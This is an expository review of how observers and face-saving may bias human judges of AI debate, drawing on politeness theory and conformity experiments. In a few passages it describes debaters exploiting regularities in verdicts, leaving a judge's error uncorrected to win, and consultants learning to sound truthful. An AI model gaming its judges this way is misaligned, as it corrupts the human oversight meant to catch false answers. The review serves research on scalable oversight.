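# Audience effects and face saving in human judging of AI debate

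## How AI debate uses a human judge, and who may be watching

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the answer that seems right. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. The verdict can serve as a check on a finished system or as a reward in training, so that the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. In the original proposal the judge is a person. People often judge arguments in front of others, such as the parties, colleagues or a supervisor who reads the results, and they sometimes say what will look good. How far this happens in AI debate is mostly an open question. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements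 behind AI training "remain strikingly under-examined".

### From question to reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge may be instructed, for example, to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

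In their example, two agents debate where to go on vacation, one answering Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which swings the judge to Alaska. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the first agent has no answer, it resigns and Bali wins. The judge only had to follow the passport problem once an agent raised it, without having to think of it alone. The agents also didn't need to go through beaches, prices and the weather in February, because two strong players will steer towards the deciding point.

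In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may agree, but experiments usually assign the sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development to defend and the other a false one. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither could answer the other until the next round.

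In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge for a verdict eight times per debate. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so a debater with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. If eight people voted instead, a single judge who switched sides for the sake of appearances would move 0.125 of the reward from one debater to the other. Because people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The model could then learn a bias that many judges shared and apply it to debates that no person had read, and so affect the systems being trained.

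### Why the judge matters so much

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure *H* that takes the question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements, the first agent wins if it can find a statement *x* such that *H(q, x, y)* = 1 for every reply *y*. Further rounds extend this alternation between "there is a statement" and "for every reply". With a fast (polynomial-time) judge and enough rounds, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Without an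 opponent, a judge who inspects a single answer can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and treat whether it applies to people as an empirical question.

*H* takes the question and the statements as input. A judge who is also thinking about an employer's reaction computes a different function, *H(q, x, y, o)*, where *o* is the observer. The theorem holds only for a suitably chosen *H*, and an observer could make a suitable *H* unsuitable. The judge in the first full experiment was an image classifier with no reputation to protect, so that experiment could not have shown this effect.

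Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that debate works as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias could end up with unbiased debates, but a judge who happily accepts misleading evidence for a favoured view would reward debaters for supplying more of it. They suspect, though they call it only an intuition, that debate helps when judging ability is above some threshold and makes matters worse when it is below. They were chiefly concerned with prejudice and confirmation bias, but debate could amplify a judge's wish to avoid embarrassment in the same way, since a debater can exploit any regularity in the verdicts, whatever its cause.

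### Consultancy

Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one assigned answer, right or wrong, to find out what the second debater contributes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with both people and GPT-4 as experts. The consultant had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, and twice a debater's length limit so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly, and so learns to sound truthful if the raters can't tell true from false.

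Researchers disagree about whether the worst case is a fair comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a version that does not force the consultant to argue for false answers, on the ground that forcing it to do so handicaps consultancy. Consultancy is common outside the laboratory. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

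Debate and consultancy put different social pressures on the judge, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In consultancy, the judge can avoid contradicting the only other party by agreeing with it, whereas a debate judge has to rule against one of the debaters. If judges protect the face of AI systems at all (face is the public self-image that a person claims), then in consultancy they are always pulled towards the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, the pulls towards the two debaters may roughly cancel, unless one debater seems more polite, more expert or easier to offend.

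### Who may see a verdict

The debaters are the judge's most direct observers. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge showed both debaters a probability for each answer every round, along with comments of up to 750 characters. The 19 participants served as both judges and debaters, and 12 of them belonged to the same university debate team, so a ruling could gain or lose a judge a teammate's goodwill. The researchers hid identities until everyone had filled in the feedback form, which should have weakened that pressure. With an AI debater, the judge doesn't risk a friendship, but still faces the discomfort of contradicting something that argues back, and perhaps a cooler tone from it if they have to keep working together. Even these pressures disappear when the judge reads a finished transcript, as Carro and colleagues' judges did, because no debater receives the verdict.

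Fellow judges can do a judge more good and more harm. Carro and colleagues tested both judges working alone and panels that deliberate or vote, and the AISI research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists discussion among raters before they rate as something to test. A judge on a panel can gain a reputation for good sense, or for holding up a decision and being wrong. Irving and Askell imagined a workforce of perhaps tens of thousands, in which peers judge each other's reasoning and the better judges receive more weight or a supervisory role. One way they suggest to identify the better judges is to compare their verdicts with those of other judges, which would reward agreeing with the majority even when it is wrong.

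An employer or researcher who reviews verdicts controls the judge's pay and future work. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) recruited judges on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and admitted only people with a 100% approval rate. A single rejected submission would exclude a judge from the next study with that rule. They paid judges $4.50, plus $0.50 for naming the true culprit in a detective story. Judges therefore had an incentive to be accurate and another to keep the reviewer satisfied. These incentives usually favour the same verdict, but they can conflict when a judge suspects that the reviewer prefers one answer.

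Michael and colleagues used a different incentive. They paid judges by the hour regardless of the verdict and ranked them on a leaderboard. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule penalizes hedging. If a judge's 90% confidence in an answer is well calibrated, reporting 90% gives an expected score of −0.47 before the length penalty, while reporting a diplomatic 60% gives −0.80. However, the lower score hurts the judge's rank, which is itself a matter of how the judge looks to others.

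Commercial raters may have more at stake. A Guardian report on contract workers who rate Google's AI products, reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), gives starting wages of $16 an hour for generalists and quotes a rater who asked for anonymity for fear of professional reprisal. The rater feared being identified as the source of critical remarks to a newspaper, which is evidence of dependence on the employer but not of distorted ratings. These workers were also not judging debates.

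The public becomes an audience when verdicts are published, or when a judge expects that they may be. Nobody cares about the verdict on a vacation question, but some questions are controversial. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges rule on claims about COVID-19. A named judge who ruled on such a claim in public could be praised by one camp and abused by another. The judge might lose standing with their own side for conceding that the other had the better argument.

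### The audience effect, defined

Psychologists use the term broadly. For Hamilton and Lind (2016), in *Audience effects*, it covers any change in behaviour that comes from being watched by another person or believing so, as distinct from the effect of someone merely being in the room. For a judge of AI debate the behaviour of interest is the verdict, which gives a narrower measure:

audience effect = P(verdict for A, observed) − P(verdict for A, private)

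with both probabilities taken for the same transcript. Suppose 400 people read one debate. Half of them learn that their verdict will stay anonymous, and 124 of those 200 (62%) choose A. The other half expect a supervisor to read their names and verdicts, and 100 of the 200 (50%) choose A. The audience effect is −12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −22 to −2. If A is the true answer, observation has cost 12 points of accuracy. If B is true, it has added 12. The measure gives a direction, and only separate knowledge of the right answer turns that into a gain or a loss. Averaging over many debates can also hide the effect entirely, if observers pull towards A in half of them and towards B in the rest.

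When Liu and colleagues reworded one side's arguments with devices such as jargon and padding, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 points. An audience experiment must instead keep the arguments the same and compare judges who are observed with judges who decide in private. It would need about 530 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points.

The definition assumes a fixed transcript, but in live judging the judge's questions shape what the debaters say next. A watched judge may ask gentler questions and so receive a different debate, and the formula omits this effect. Irving and Askell report an informal debate on quantum computing in which one lay judge questioned the debaters throughout. They then showed the transcript to several other judges, in case facial expressions had given the liar away. All the judges picked the honest debater. With more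 judges, the same design could compare those who face the debaters with those who only read the transcript.

It is also hard to make judging fully private. Hamilton and Lind note the difficulty of making participants feel unobserved when they know that an experimenter will examine their data, and a verdict that feeds into training always leaves a record. In practice, "private" means hidden from a particular observer, so an experiment compares more observation with less. If even the private group feels watched, the comparison may understate the effect of an audience.

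### Three things that can change

One possible explanation for a shift from 62% to 50% is that some judges publicly announce B while still privately believing A. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) call this compliance in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*. One would suspect compliance in the experiment reported in *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, where people moved their ratings of abstract images towards a higher-ranked partner's more in public than when they were anonymous.

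Judges may instead come to believe B, which Sowden and colleagues call acceptance. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* traces the distinction to the psychologist Herbert Kelman in the years after the first conformity experiments. A judge can change their belief for good reasons, for instance when a fellow judge has noticed a flaw that everyone else missed. But if the fellow judge explains the flaw, that adds an argument, and the change in belief is no longer purely an audience effect.

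Asking the judges again in confidence can show whether they were complying or had changed their minds. If the 200 observed judges return to about 62% for A when they answer in secret, they were complying, and if they stay near 50%, they have changed their minds. The reward is the same in both cases because training uses only the verdict. The remedies differ because a secret vote can recover a belief a judge was hiding but cannot restore one the judge has given up.

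Observation can also change how carefully a judge reads, without favouring either answer. A judge who expects scrutiny may reread the transcript, or may be distracted by worry about looking foolish. Hamilton and Lind report that a large meta-analysis broadly supports the old generalisation that people under observation do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. *Inhibiting responses under the watch of a recently synchronized peer increases self-monitoring* summarises a later synthesis of 14 studies, which linked high self-esteem to better performance under observation and neuroticism to worse. AI debate is meant for questions that the judge finds hard, so the generalisation suggests that observation would make judging worse. But it rests on tasks such as anagrams, memory tests and balancing, and weighing two arguments at one's own pace may be different from all of these.

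## Politeness theory: what a judge risks by giving a verdict

An observer can shift a verdict only if the judge has something to gain or lose in the observer's eyes. Sociologists and linguists call this "face" and have worked out in some detail which acts threaten it. Most of their work concerns how people word things in conversation, but a verdict in AI debate may be a single letter, so the theory needs some adapting to apply to a judge.

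### Goffman on face

The modern idea of face goes back to "On Face-Work", a 1955 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). In any encounter, he writes, people act out a "line", a pattern of words and behaviour that expresses their view of the situation and of everyone in it. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. A judge who questions two debaters with an air of competence has claimed to be competent, and then has to keep appearing so.

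People are expected to protect their own face and to spare other people's. As a result, Goffman argues, they usually accept each other's lines, often by giving "temporary lip service" to judgments they don't share. He considers this gap between what people say and what they believe a normal condition of talk, but notes that some people exploit it. Street salesmen, for example, may take a line that will be discredited unless the customer buys, and the customer may buy to spare them embarrassment. A judge could feel the same pressure to accept a claim if a debater has rested a whole case on it.

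People can disagree and still be considerate. Goffman notes that opponents can differ openly, and even fight a duel, as long as each treats the other as a fair player. An AI debate is a game whose rules require somebody to lose, so a debater can lose without losing face. This is a good reason to expect face to matter less in judging than in ordinary conversation.

Goffman also describes conditions that change how much face matters. People take more care over the feelings of the powerful. He quotes a civil servant's cynical remark that a junior clerk's feelings need not be considered when removing him or her from a post, while a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation". People who will never meet again can accept humiliations that would make further dealings awkward. Face matters less in written contact, because each side has to infer the other's line from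 things like written statements and work records.

An online worker who reads a transcript of two AI systems therefore has little reason to save face in front of the debaters. The worker does have reason to protect their own record, since a recruitment platform keeps it and the next researcher may consult it. Goffman argued from etiquette, anecdote and ethnography and measured nothing, so readers cannot tell from the essay how large any of these effects might be.

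### Two kinds of face and five ways to threaten them

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of polite wording on Goffman's idea. They studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and British and American English. They found close parallels in how speakers of these unrelated languages phrase things, and proposed that politeness explains them.

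Politeness theory divides face into two wants. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. A face-threatening act by its nature damages one or the other. Criticism and contradiction threaten the hearer's positive face, while orders and requests threaten the hearer's negative face. Speakers can also threaten their own face. *Social interaction and face*, a teaching text on the theory, lists apologies among the acts that threaten the speaker's positive face.

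A speaker who is considering such an act has five strategies, in order of increasing caution. Suppose a judge has to tell the debater who argued for a holiday in Bali that Alaska has won:

1. The judge can say it baldly: "Alaska wins."
2. Positive politeness appeals to the wish for approval: "You argued this really well and I was with you for most of it, but Alaska wins."
3. Negative politeness appeals to the wish not to be imposed on: "I'm sorry to press this, and I may have missed something, but I think Alaska wins."
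4. An off-record remark is a hint that the judge can later disown: "That passport problem is hard to get round."
5. The judge can say nothing and give no ruling.

In the first four cases the judge holds the same opinion and conveys it more or less clearly. The theory is therefore much more informative about how a judge would phrase a ruling than about whether the judge would change it. But a form that records only "A" or "B" removes the three tactful options, and a form that requires an answer removes silence too. A judge who finds the bald ruling too uncomfortable can then avoid it only by giving the other answer. If this is right, a comment box could protect the verdict by letting the judge express tact there instead. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had a comment box and a probability scale.

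### The weight of a ruling

Brown and Levinson's speakers choose a strategy according to how serious the threat is, which they express as a sum:

W = D(speaker, hearer) + P(hearer over speaker) + R(act)

*D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious an imposition or insult the act is in their culture. The speaker chooses a more cautious strategy as the weight *W* increases. The ratings below are invented, with each term on a scale from 0 to 5.

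| Situation | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor overrules a respected expert in private | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| The contractor does the same in front of a manager | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| An anonymous judge reads a transcript and rules against a debater | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The formula has no term for the manager because it describes only one speaker and one hearer. The table therefore includes the manager only indirectly, through the assumption that a contradiction is more insulting when someone else is listening. One could instead calculate a separate weight for what the contractor risks with the manager, say 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, but the formula gives no rule for combining that 9 with the 10 for the expert. This is a serious gap because audience effects are, by definition, caused by observers.

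The anonymous judge's 6 is also misleading. Five of the six points come from distance, because the formula gives more weight to a threat against a stranger than against a friend. Goffman, however, thought that strangers with no future together had less to fear. They can both be right if a stranger needs tact only when they hear the ruling, and then needs more than a friend would. A debater in a finished transcript never hears the verdict, so there is no weight to calculate.

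### Four risky acts

Ruling against a debater threatens the debater's positive face because it implies that the debater was wrong or unconvincing. Experiments on politeness towards computers can test whether people feel the same about ruling against a machine. A ruling can also threaten the face of people outside the debate, such as a colleague who ruled the other way or a manager who chose the expert the judge overruled. The judge could also lose face if the ruling later turns out to be wrong.

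The judge's role reduces these risks. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020) give the example of a teacher who assigns homework in *Keeping Up Appearances*. The pupils may be reluctant, but the teacher has the right and the duty to assign homework, so doing so doesn't count as an attack on their negative face. A judge has a similar right to rule. That right probably protects a professional arbitrator better than it protects a contract worker who has to overrule a famous scientist, because the worker's claim to the role is weaker.

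When a judge asks a question that reveals ignorance, the main risk is to the judge's own positive face. The question also imposes slightly on the debater, who has to stop and explain. Goffman notes that people caught lacking an ability often defend themselves by saying they never had it. A judge can do this in advance by saying "I know no chemistry" before the debate starts, so that a naive question later doesn't threaten the judge's face. A judge who has already nodded through two rounds of chemistry will find it harder to ask, and may prefer to guess. The verdict then suffers because the judge didn't ask, and a transcript wouldn't show that the judge had a question.

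Reversing an earlier verdict threatens the judge's own face because it admits a mistake. Goffman thought a sudden change of line does harm partly because other people have built on the old one and are left prepared for the wrong thing. A reversal therefore also hurts the debater who thought the point was won and anyone who endorsed the first verdict. A judge who reports a probability after every round faces a small version of this problem each time. Experiments on people who have publicly stated an opinion test how strongly they are drawn to stick with it.

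A debater who corrects the judge threatens the judge's positive face. Goffman describes a four-step ritual for repairing such damage. For example, the debater challenges the judge by pointing out a misread passage, the judge offers an excuse, perhaps that the passage was long, the debater accepts it, and the judge gives thanks. The judge can then use the correction with little loss of face. Without the ritual, the judge may resent the debater, and Goffman gives fear of this kind of hostility as one motive for sparing other people's faces. A debater who wants to win may therefore leave a judge's mistake uncorrected, particularly if correcting it would help only a little. Correcting the judge also puts the debater's own face at risk, since the judge may have read the passage correctly.

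### Polite speech as a calculation

Brown and Levinson's speakers weigh the wish to be clear against the wish to spare the hearer, but the formula does not show how they trade one for the other. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, put the trade-off into a mathematical model and tested it. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poetry, how good it was. Ann knows what it deserves, on a scale from zero to three hearts. She can reply that it was, or that it wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, so she has eight possible replies. Each reply has a utility:

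U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C

The first term, *U_inf*, rewards informativeness. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the true rating after hearing the reply. The second term, *U_soc*, rewards kindness. It is the rating that the reply leads Bob to expect, assuming he enjoys thinking his poem was good. The three weights, written ω, represent how much Ann cares about each goal, and *C* is a penalty for using more words.

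The third term, *U_pres*, rewards Ann for looking good. Bob infers from her words which rating, and which mixture of honesty and kindness, would have led her to say them. He learns little from "amazing", because a kind speaker would say it of any poem, but he believes "terrible", because a kind speaker would avoid it. Ann anticipates these inferences, and *U_pres* is the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the mixture of motives she wants him to see in her. She then picks each reply with a probability proportional to exp(αU), so the larger α is, the more often she picks the best reply.

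A calculation with only the first two goals shows when a white lie scores higher than the truth. Suppose the poem deserves one heart. If Ann says "bad", Bob gives the true rating a 60% probability and expects 0.8 hearts. If she says "amazing", he gives it a 5% probability and expects 2.8 hearts. (These figures are invented.) With a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, "bad" scores 0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.12, and "amazing" scores 0.7 × (−3.00) + 0.3 × 2.8 = −1.26, so Ann tells the truth. If the weight on information falls below about 0.45, "amazing" scores higher.

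Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States to choose Ann's replies. Each person read twelve scenarios, one for each combination of the four ratings and Ann's three possible goals, which were to be informative, kind, or both. The instructions never mentioned looking good. When the poem was poor and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants often had her say something indirect, such as "It wasn't terrible". Ann can't fully satisfy either goal, but a reply like this signals that she cares about both.

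The full model explained 97% of the variance in the choices, compared with 96% for a version that left out kindness and 92% for one that left out looking good. The differences are small partly because participants hardly ever chose certain replies, so any sensible model can fit well. The researchers therefore also compared the models using Bayes factors, which penalise unneeded flexibility. The Bayes factor was at least 50,000 to 1 in favour of the full model over its nearest rival.

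When Ann wanted to be both honest and kind, the estimated weights were 0.36 on information, 0.11 on kindness and 0.54 on looking good. When she only wanted to give accurate feedback, the weight on looking good was even larger, at 0.62. In the model, a speaker who wants to look honest is more negative than honesty requires, and says blunt things that nobody would say out of kindness. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a whole group could become too critical in this way. A judge whose manager admires rigour might rule against a likeable debater for the same reason, so concern for appearances can make a verdict harsher as well as kinder.

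This is good evidence that people expect speakers to care about how they look, but weaker evidence about judges. The participants chose words for Ann, an imaginary woman who already knew how good the poem was, whereas a judge has to work out who is right. The weights also multiply quantities in different units, log probabilities and hearts, so a weight of 0.54 doesn't mean that looking good supplied 54% of anyone's motivation. Finally, Ann could say "It wasn't terrible", but a judge with only two buttons has no equivalent option.

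### A verdict with a face cost

The same kind of trade-off gives a rule for a judge who must choose between A and B. The rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the judge's confidence that A is right, *a* the weight on accuracy and *f* the weight on face. Ruling for A costs the judge *c_A* in face, and ruling for B costs *c_B*. The two verdicts are then worth:

- ruling for A: a · p − f · c_A
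- ruling for B: a · (1 − p) − f · c_B

When *c_A* is larger than *c_B*, the judge rules for B if

f / a > (2p − 1) / (c_A − c_B)

Suppose the judge is 70% sure that A is right, that ruling for A has a face cost of 0.5, and that ruling for B has none. The right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the judge switches to B once the weight on face exceeds 0.8 times the weight on accuracy. If the judge's confidence is well calibrated, switching lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 30%.

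The threshold depends heavily on confidence. A judge who is 90% sure of A switches only when face has 1.6 times the weight of accuracy, while a judge who is 55% sure switches at 0.2 times. A mild concern for face would therefore change verdicts in close debates but not in easy ones. Only the difference in face threat between the two verdicts matters, so if both debaters would be equally offended, a judge follows the evidence however much they care about offending people. In consultancy, the threats can't cancel this way.

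Asking for a probability changes the picture. Take the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, in base 2 and without its penalty for length, and suppose that the face cost grows in proportion to the probability *r* that the judge reports for A. With the numbers above, the judge chooses *r* to maximise

0.7 · log₂(r) + 0.3 · log₂(1 − r) − 0.4r

The best report is about 64%. At the weights where a judge with two buttons is about to switch, a judge with a scale lowers the answer by six points and still favours A. Any loss of face, however small, moves the reported probability a little, whereas a two-way verdict stays the same until the loss crosses the threshold. Researchers who want to detect a weak audience effect would therefore do better to collect probabilities.

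### Counting face acts in real persuasion

These calculations assume that researchers can identify threats to face in real conversations. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé tried this on 296 online conversations in which one person asked another to donate part of their earnings from the task to the charity Save the Children. They labelled each utterance by whether it raised or attacked face, whether that face was positive or negative, and whether it belonged to the speaker or the hearer, giving eight kinds of face act. For example, a refusal to donate raises the speaker's own negative face. After five revisions of the scheme, the two annotators' labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

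Although the participants were anonymous to each other and had roughly equal power, about 60% of the persuaders' utterances counted as face acts. So anonymity and a text-only channel don't remove this kind of behaviour, at least when one person is asking another for money. The count depends on the coders' definitions, which don't show what the hearer felt. For example, Brown and Levinson class a compliment as a threat to the hearer's negative face, while Dutt and colleagues decided that it raises positive face.

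In the 231 conversations that ended in a donation, 23.1% of persuaders' utterances raised the hearer's positive face, through praise or agreement for example, compared with 16.2% in the 65 conversations that didn't. Criticism and other attacks on the hearer's positive face made up 0.7% of persuaders' utterances in the successful conversations and 2.7% in the others. It is unclear whether persuaders won donations by being nice or were thanking people who had already agreed to donate.

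Dutt and colleagues then trained a neural network to label face acts and predict the outcome. It predicted donations with an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. The network updated its estimate of the chance of a donation after each utterance. The estimate tended to rise when persuaders made the request less of an imposition (a coefficient of 0.029) and to fall when they praised themselves or the charity (−0.052). It also rose with utterances that contained no face act (0.031), many of them greetings and small talk, and when persuaders imposed on the hearer, which the researchers regard as an error in what the network learned. These coefficients describe the network's estimates and can't show that any remark changed anybody's mind.

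The person deciding whether to donate resembles a judge in consultancy, who also faces a single persuader. But the decision to donate has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether tact leads people to make mistakes. Its coding scheme may be more useful for research on AI debate. Annotators could apply it to judges' questions and comments to check whether judges treat some debaters more gently than others, even when the verdicts look fair.

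### Objections to the theory

Brown and Levinson presented their model as universal. Critics say it reflects Western societies that value individual freedom, and that Japanese speakers, for instance, use honorifics even when nothing threatens anyone's face. *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited* (2017) tested the formula on American, East Asian and Latin American participants. The seriousness of the imposition had a statistically significant effect on how much politeness participants thought necessary in the American and Latin American samples, but not in the East Asian sample.

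*The Background of politeness universals* reproduces a passage in which the linguist Geoffrey Leech defended a weaker universalism. Leech accepted that polite behaviour differs greatly between societies, but saw "a common pragmatic and behavioural basis" beneath the differences. The 2017 result is compatible with this. Everyone might care about distance, power and imposition but weight them differently, and an effect that is significant in one sample but not in another may not differ much between the two. But if the weights vary by culture, researchers have to measure them in each population of judges before they can use the formula to predict anything there. In a pool of judges from several countries, opposite tendencies could also cancel out in the average.

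In *What's in an FTA?*, Jim O'Driscoll (2007) argues that Brown and Levinson's additive formula doesn't work and that no act is face-threatening in every context. O'Driscoll instead multiplies two quantities: how much the act would change someone's face, and how salient face is to the participants at that moment. This handles the anonymous judge better. If nobody is thinking about face, the severity is zero however harsh the ruling, whereas Brown and Levinson's sum came to 6. Multiplying by salience also accounts for observers, because being watched makes people think about how they look.

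An experiment could separate the two views by comparing mild and humiliating rulings. A manager's presence should matter equally for both if it adds a fixed amount to the weight of the face threat, but much more for the humiliating ruling if it multiplies that weight. O'Driscoll's evidence is mostly a close reading of one moment in one encounter. Because that account ultimately relies on the participants' reactions to settle how severe an act was, the theory is hard to use for predicting a verdict.

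Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that research in Brown and Levinson's tradition deals with how people soften threats to face, and that this is not the same thing as politeness. The distinction matters little for judging, where the question is whether the judge softens a verdict. Their other criticism, that researchers should study rude behaviour as well as polite behaviour, matters more for judging. Culpeper (2013), in *Impoliteness*, treats rudeness as largely intentional, with strategies of its own.

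Judges may have reasons to be rude. Goffman described encounters that people treat as contests, where they score points by making others look bad, and thought that "an audience to the struggle is almost a necessity". A judge who enjoys exposing an expert in front of colleagues gains face from a harsh ruling, so the face cost in the verdict rule becomes negative. Defenders of the theory can point to Brown (2017), *Politeness and impoliteness*, which describes the field's shift towards studying both as things that people negotiate in a particular setting. The verdict rule can take a negative cost unchanged, but someone then has to find out which judges want to seem kind and which want to seem tough, and the original formula doesn't help with that.

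### Predictions and what the theory cannot measure

This adaptation of the theory makes predictions that an experiment could refute. It predicts that judges will favour a high-status debater more when that debater, or an ally, will learn who gave the verdict. The effect should be largest in close debates, and smaller when judges can add a gracious comment or report a probability. The theory also predicts that judges will ask fewer naive questions when colleagues can read them, and will stick more firmly to an earlier verdict if others have seen it.

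However, a researcher cannot tell from a verdict alone how much concern for face influenced it. Under the rule above, a judge who gives face 0.8 times the weight of accuracy and is 65% confident in A will rule for B, as will a judge who gives face no weight and is 45% confident in A. Asking for a second, confidential answer can help distinguish the two judges if they trust that it will stay confidential. Ratings of distance, power and imposition cannot replace that answer, because a researcher who assigns them after seeing the verdict can make the formula fit almost anything.

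Status makes a verdict harder to interpret, because a respected expert is awkward to contradict and also more likely than most people to be right. A judge who sides with the expert may be saving face or may be reasonably relying on the expert's record. Politeness theory offers no test to distinguish these explanations, but an audience experiment does, because it changes only the observer.

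## Laboratory experiments on judging in public and under accountability

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that vary who sees a person's judgment. Most of the early ones asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task so easy that wrong answers almost always came from the influence of the other people in the room. In later experiments, researchers told people that they would have to justify their judgments to someone, which is closer to a paid judge's position. None of these experiments used AI debaters, and few gave people arguments to weigh.

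### Calling out the length of a line

In Solomon Asch's experiments, a group of people looked at a line and took turns saying aloud which of three other lines matched it. All but one worked for the experimenter and named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. Asch writes that the real participant had to answer "just after a group of equals had stated a wrong judgment". People who did the task alone made almost no mistakes. Asch's 123 participants erred on 36.8% of the trials where the group was wrong, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

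One or two opponents had little effect, but Asch argued in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) that three were enough for the full effect. A judge who disagrees with a single colleague may therefore feel much less pressure than one who disagrees with three.

A participant who named the wrong line may have wanted to avoid looking odd, or may have decided that so many people were unlikely to be mistaken. Asch's basic experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, because the participant both heard the others' answers and gave his own in front of them.

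### Two reasons to go along

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named two kinds of social influence: normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence, which is the use of what others say "as evidence about reality". They usually occur together, but someone who wants to fit in can say things they don't believe, and someone with no wish to agree with an opponent can still accept the opponent's claim as evidence. A judge of AI debate constantly has to accept claims as evidence in this way. Informational influence from a well-informed colleague may improve a verdict, but normative influence improves it only by chance.

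Their experiment tried to reduce normative influence without changing the information. The participants were 101 psychology students at New York University, each grouped with three supposed fellow participants. They judged 18 sets of lines while looking at them and 18 from memory, and the others were wrong on 24 of the 36. In the face-to-face version, everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that seemed to show the other three's answers. An accomplice worked the lights, and all the students were told that they were Subject No. 3.

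Some students also wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. They wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, a signed sheet that they handed to the experimenter, or a toy writing pad that they wiped clean after each trial.

| Setting | First answer written on | People | Mean errors out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | nothing | 13 | 7.08 |
| Face to face | unsigned sheet | 12 | 1.67 |
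| Face to face | signed sheet | 13 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous | erasable pad | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous | unsigned sheet | 11 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous | signed sheet | 13 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | nothing | 15 | 12.47 |

Among students who wrote nothing down, the error rate was 29.5% face to face and 24.7% in the booths. Removing the visible audience lowered the error rate by about five percentage points, leaving roughly five-sixths of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people had also used the others' answers as information. However, questionnaires showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous, and students who knew this might have made fewer errors.

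A group prize had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate of twenty groups, and errors more than doubled, although each error made the group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned a feeling of obligation to the group, and none did in the condition without a prize. Deutsch and Gerard therefore attribute the increase to normative influence. The prize may also have made the other members' answers look more trustworthy, but Deutsch and Gerard argue that the others were plainly able and willing to answer correctly in both conditions. The questionnaire answers support their view but can't rule out the other explanation. Under either explanation, a team bonus for accurate verdicts could make judges who see one another's answers less accurate.

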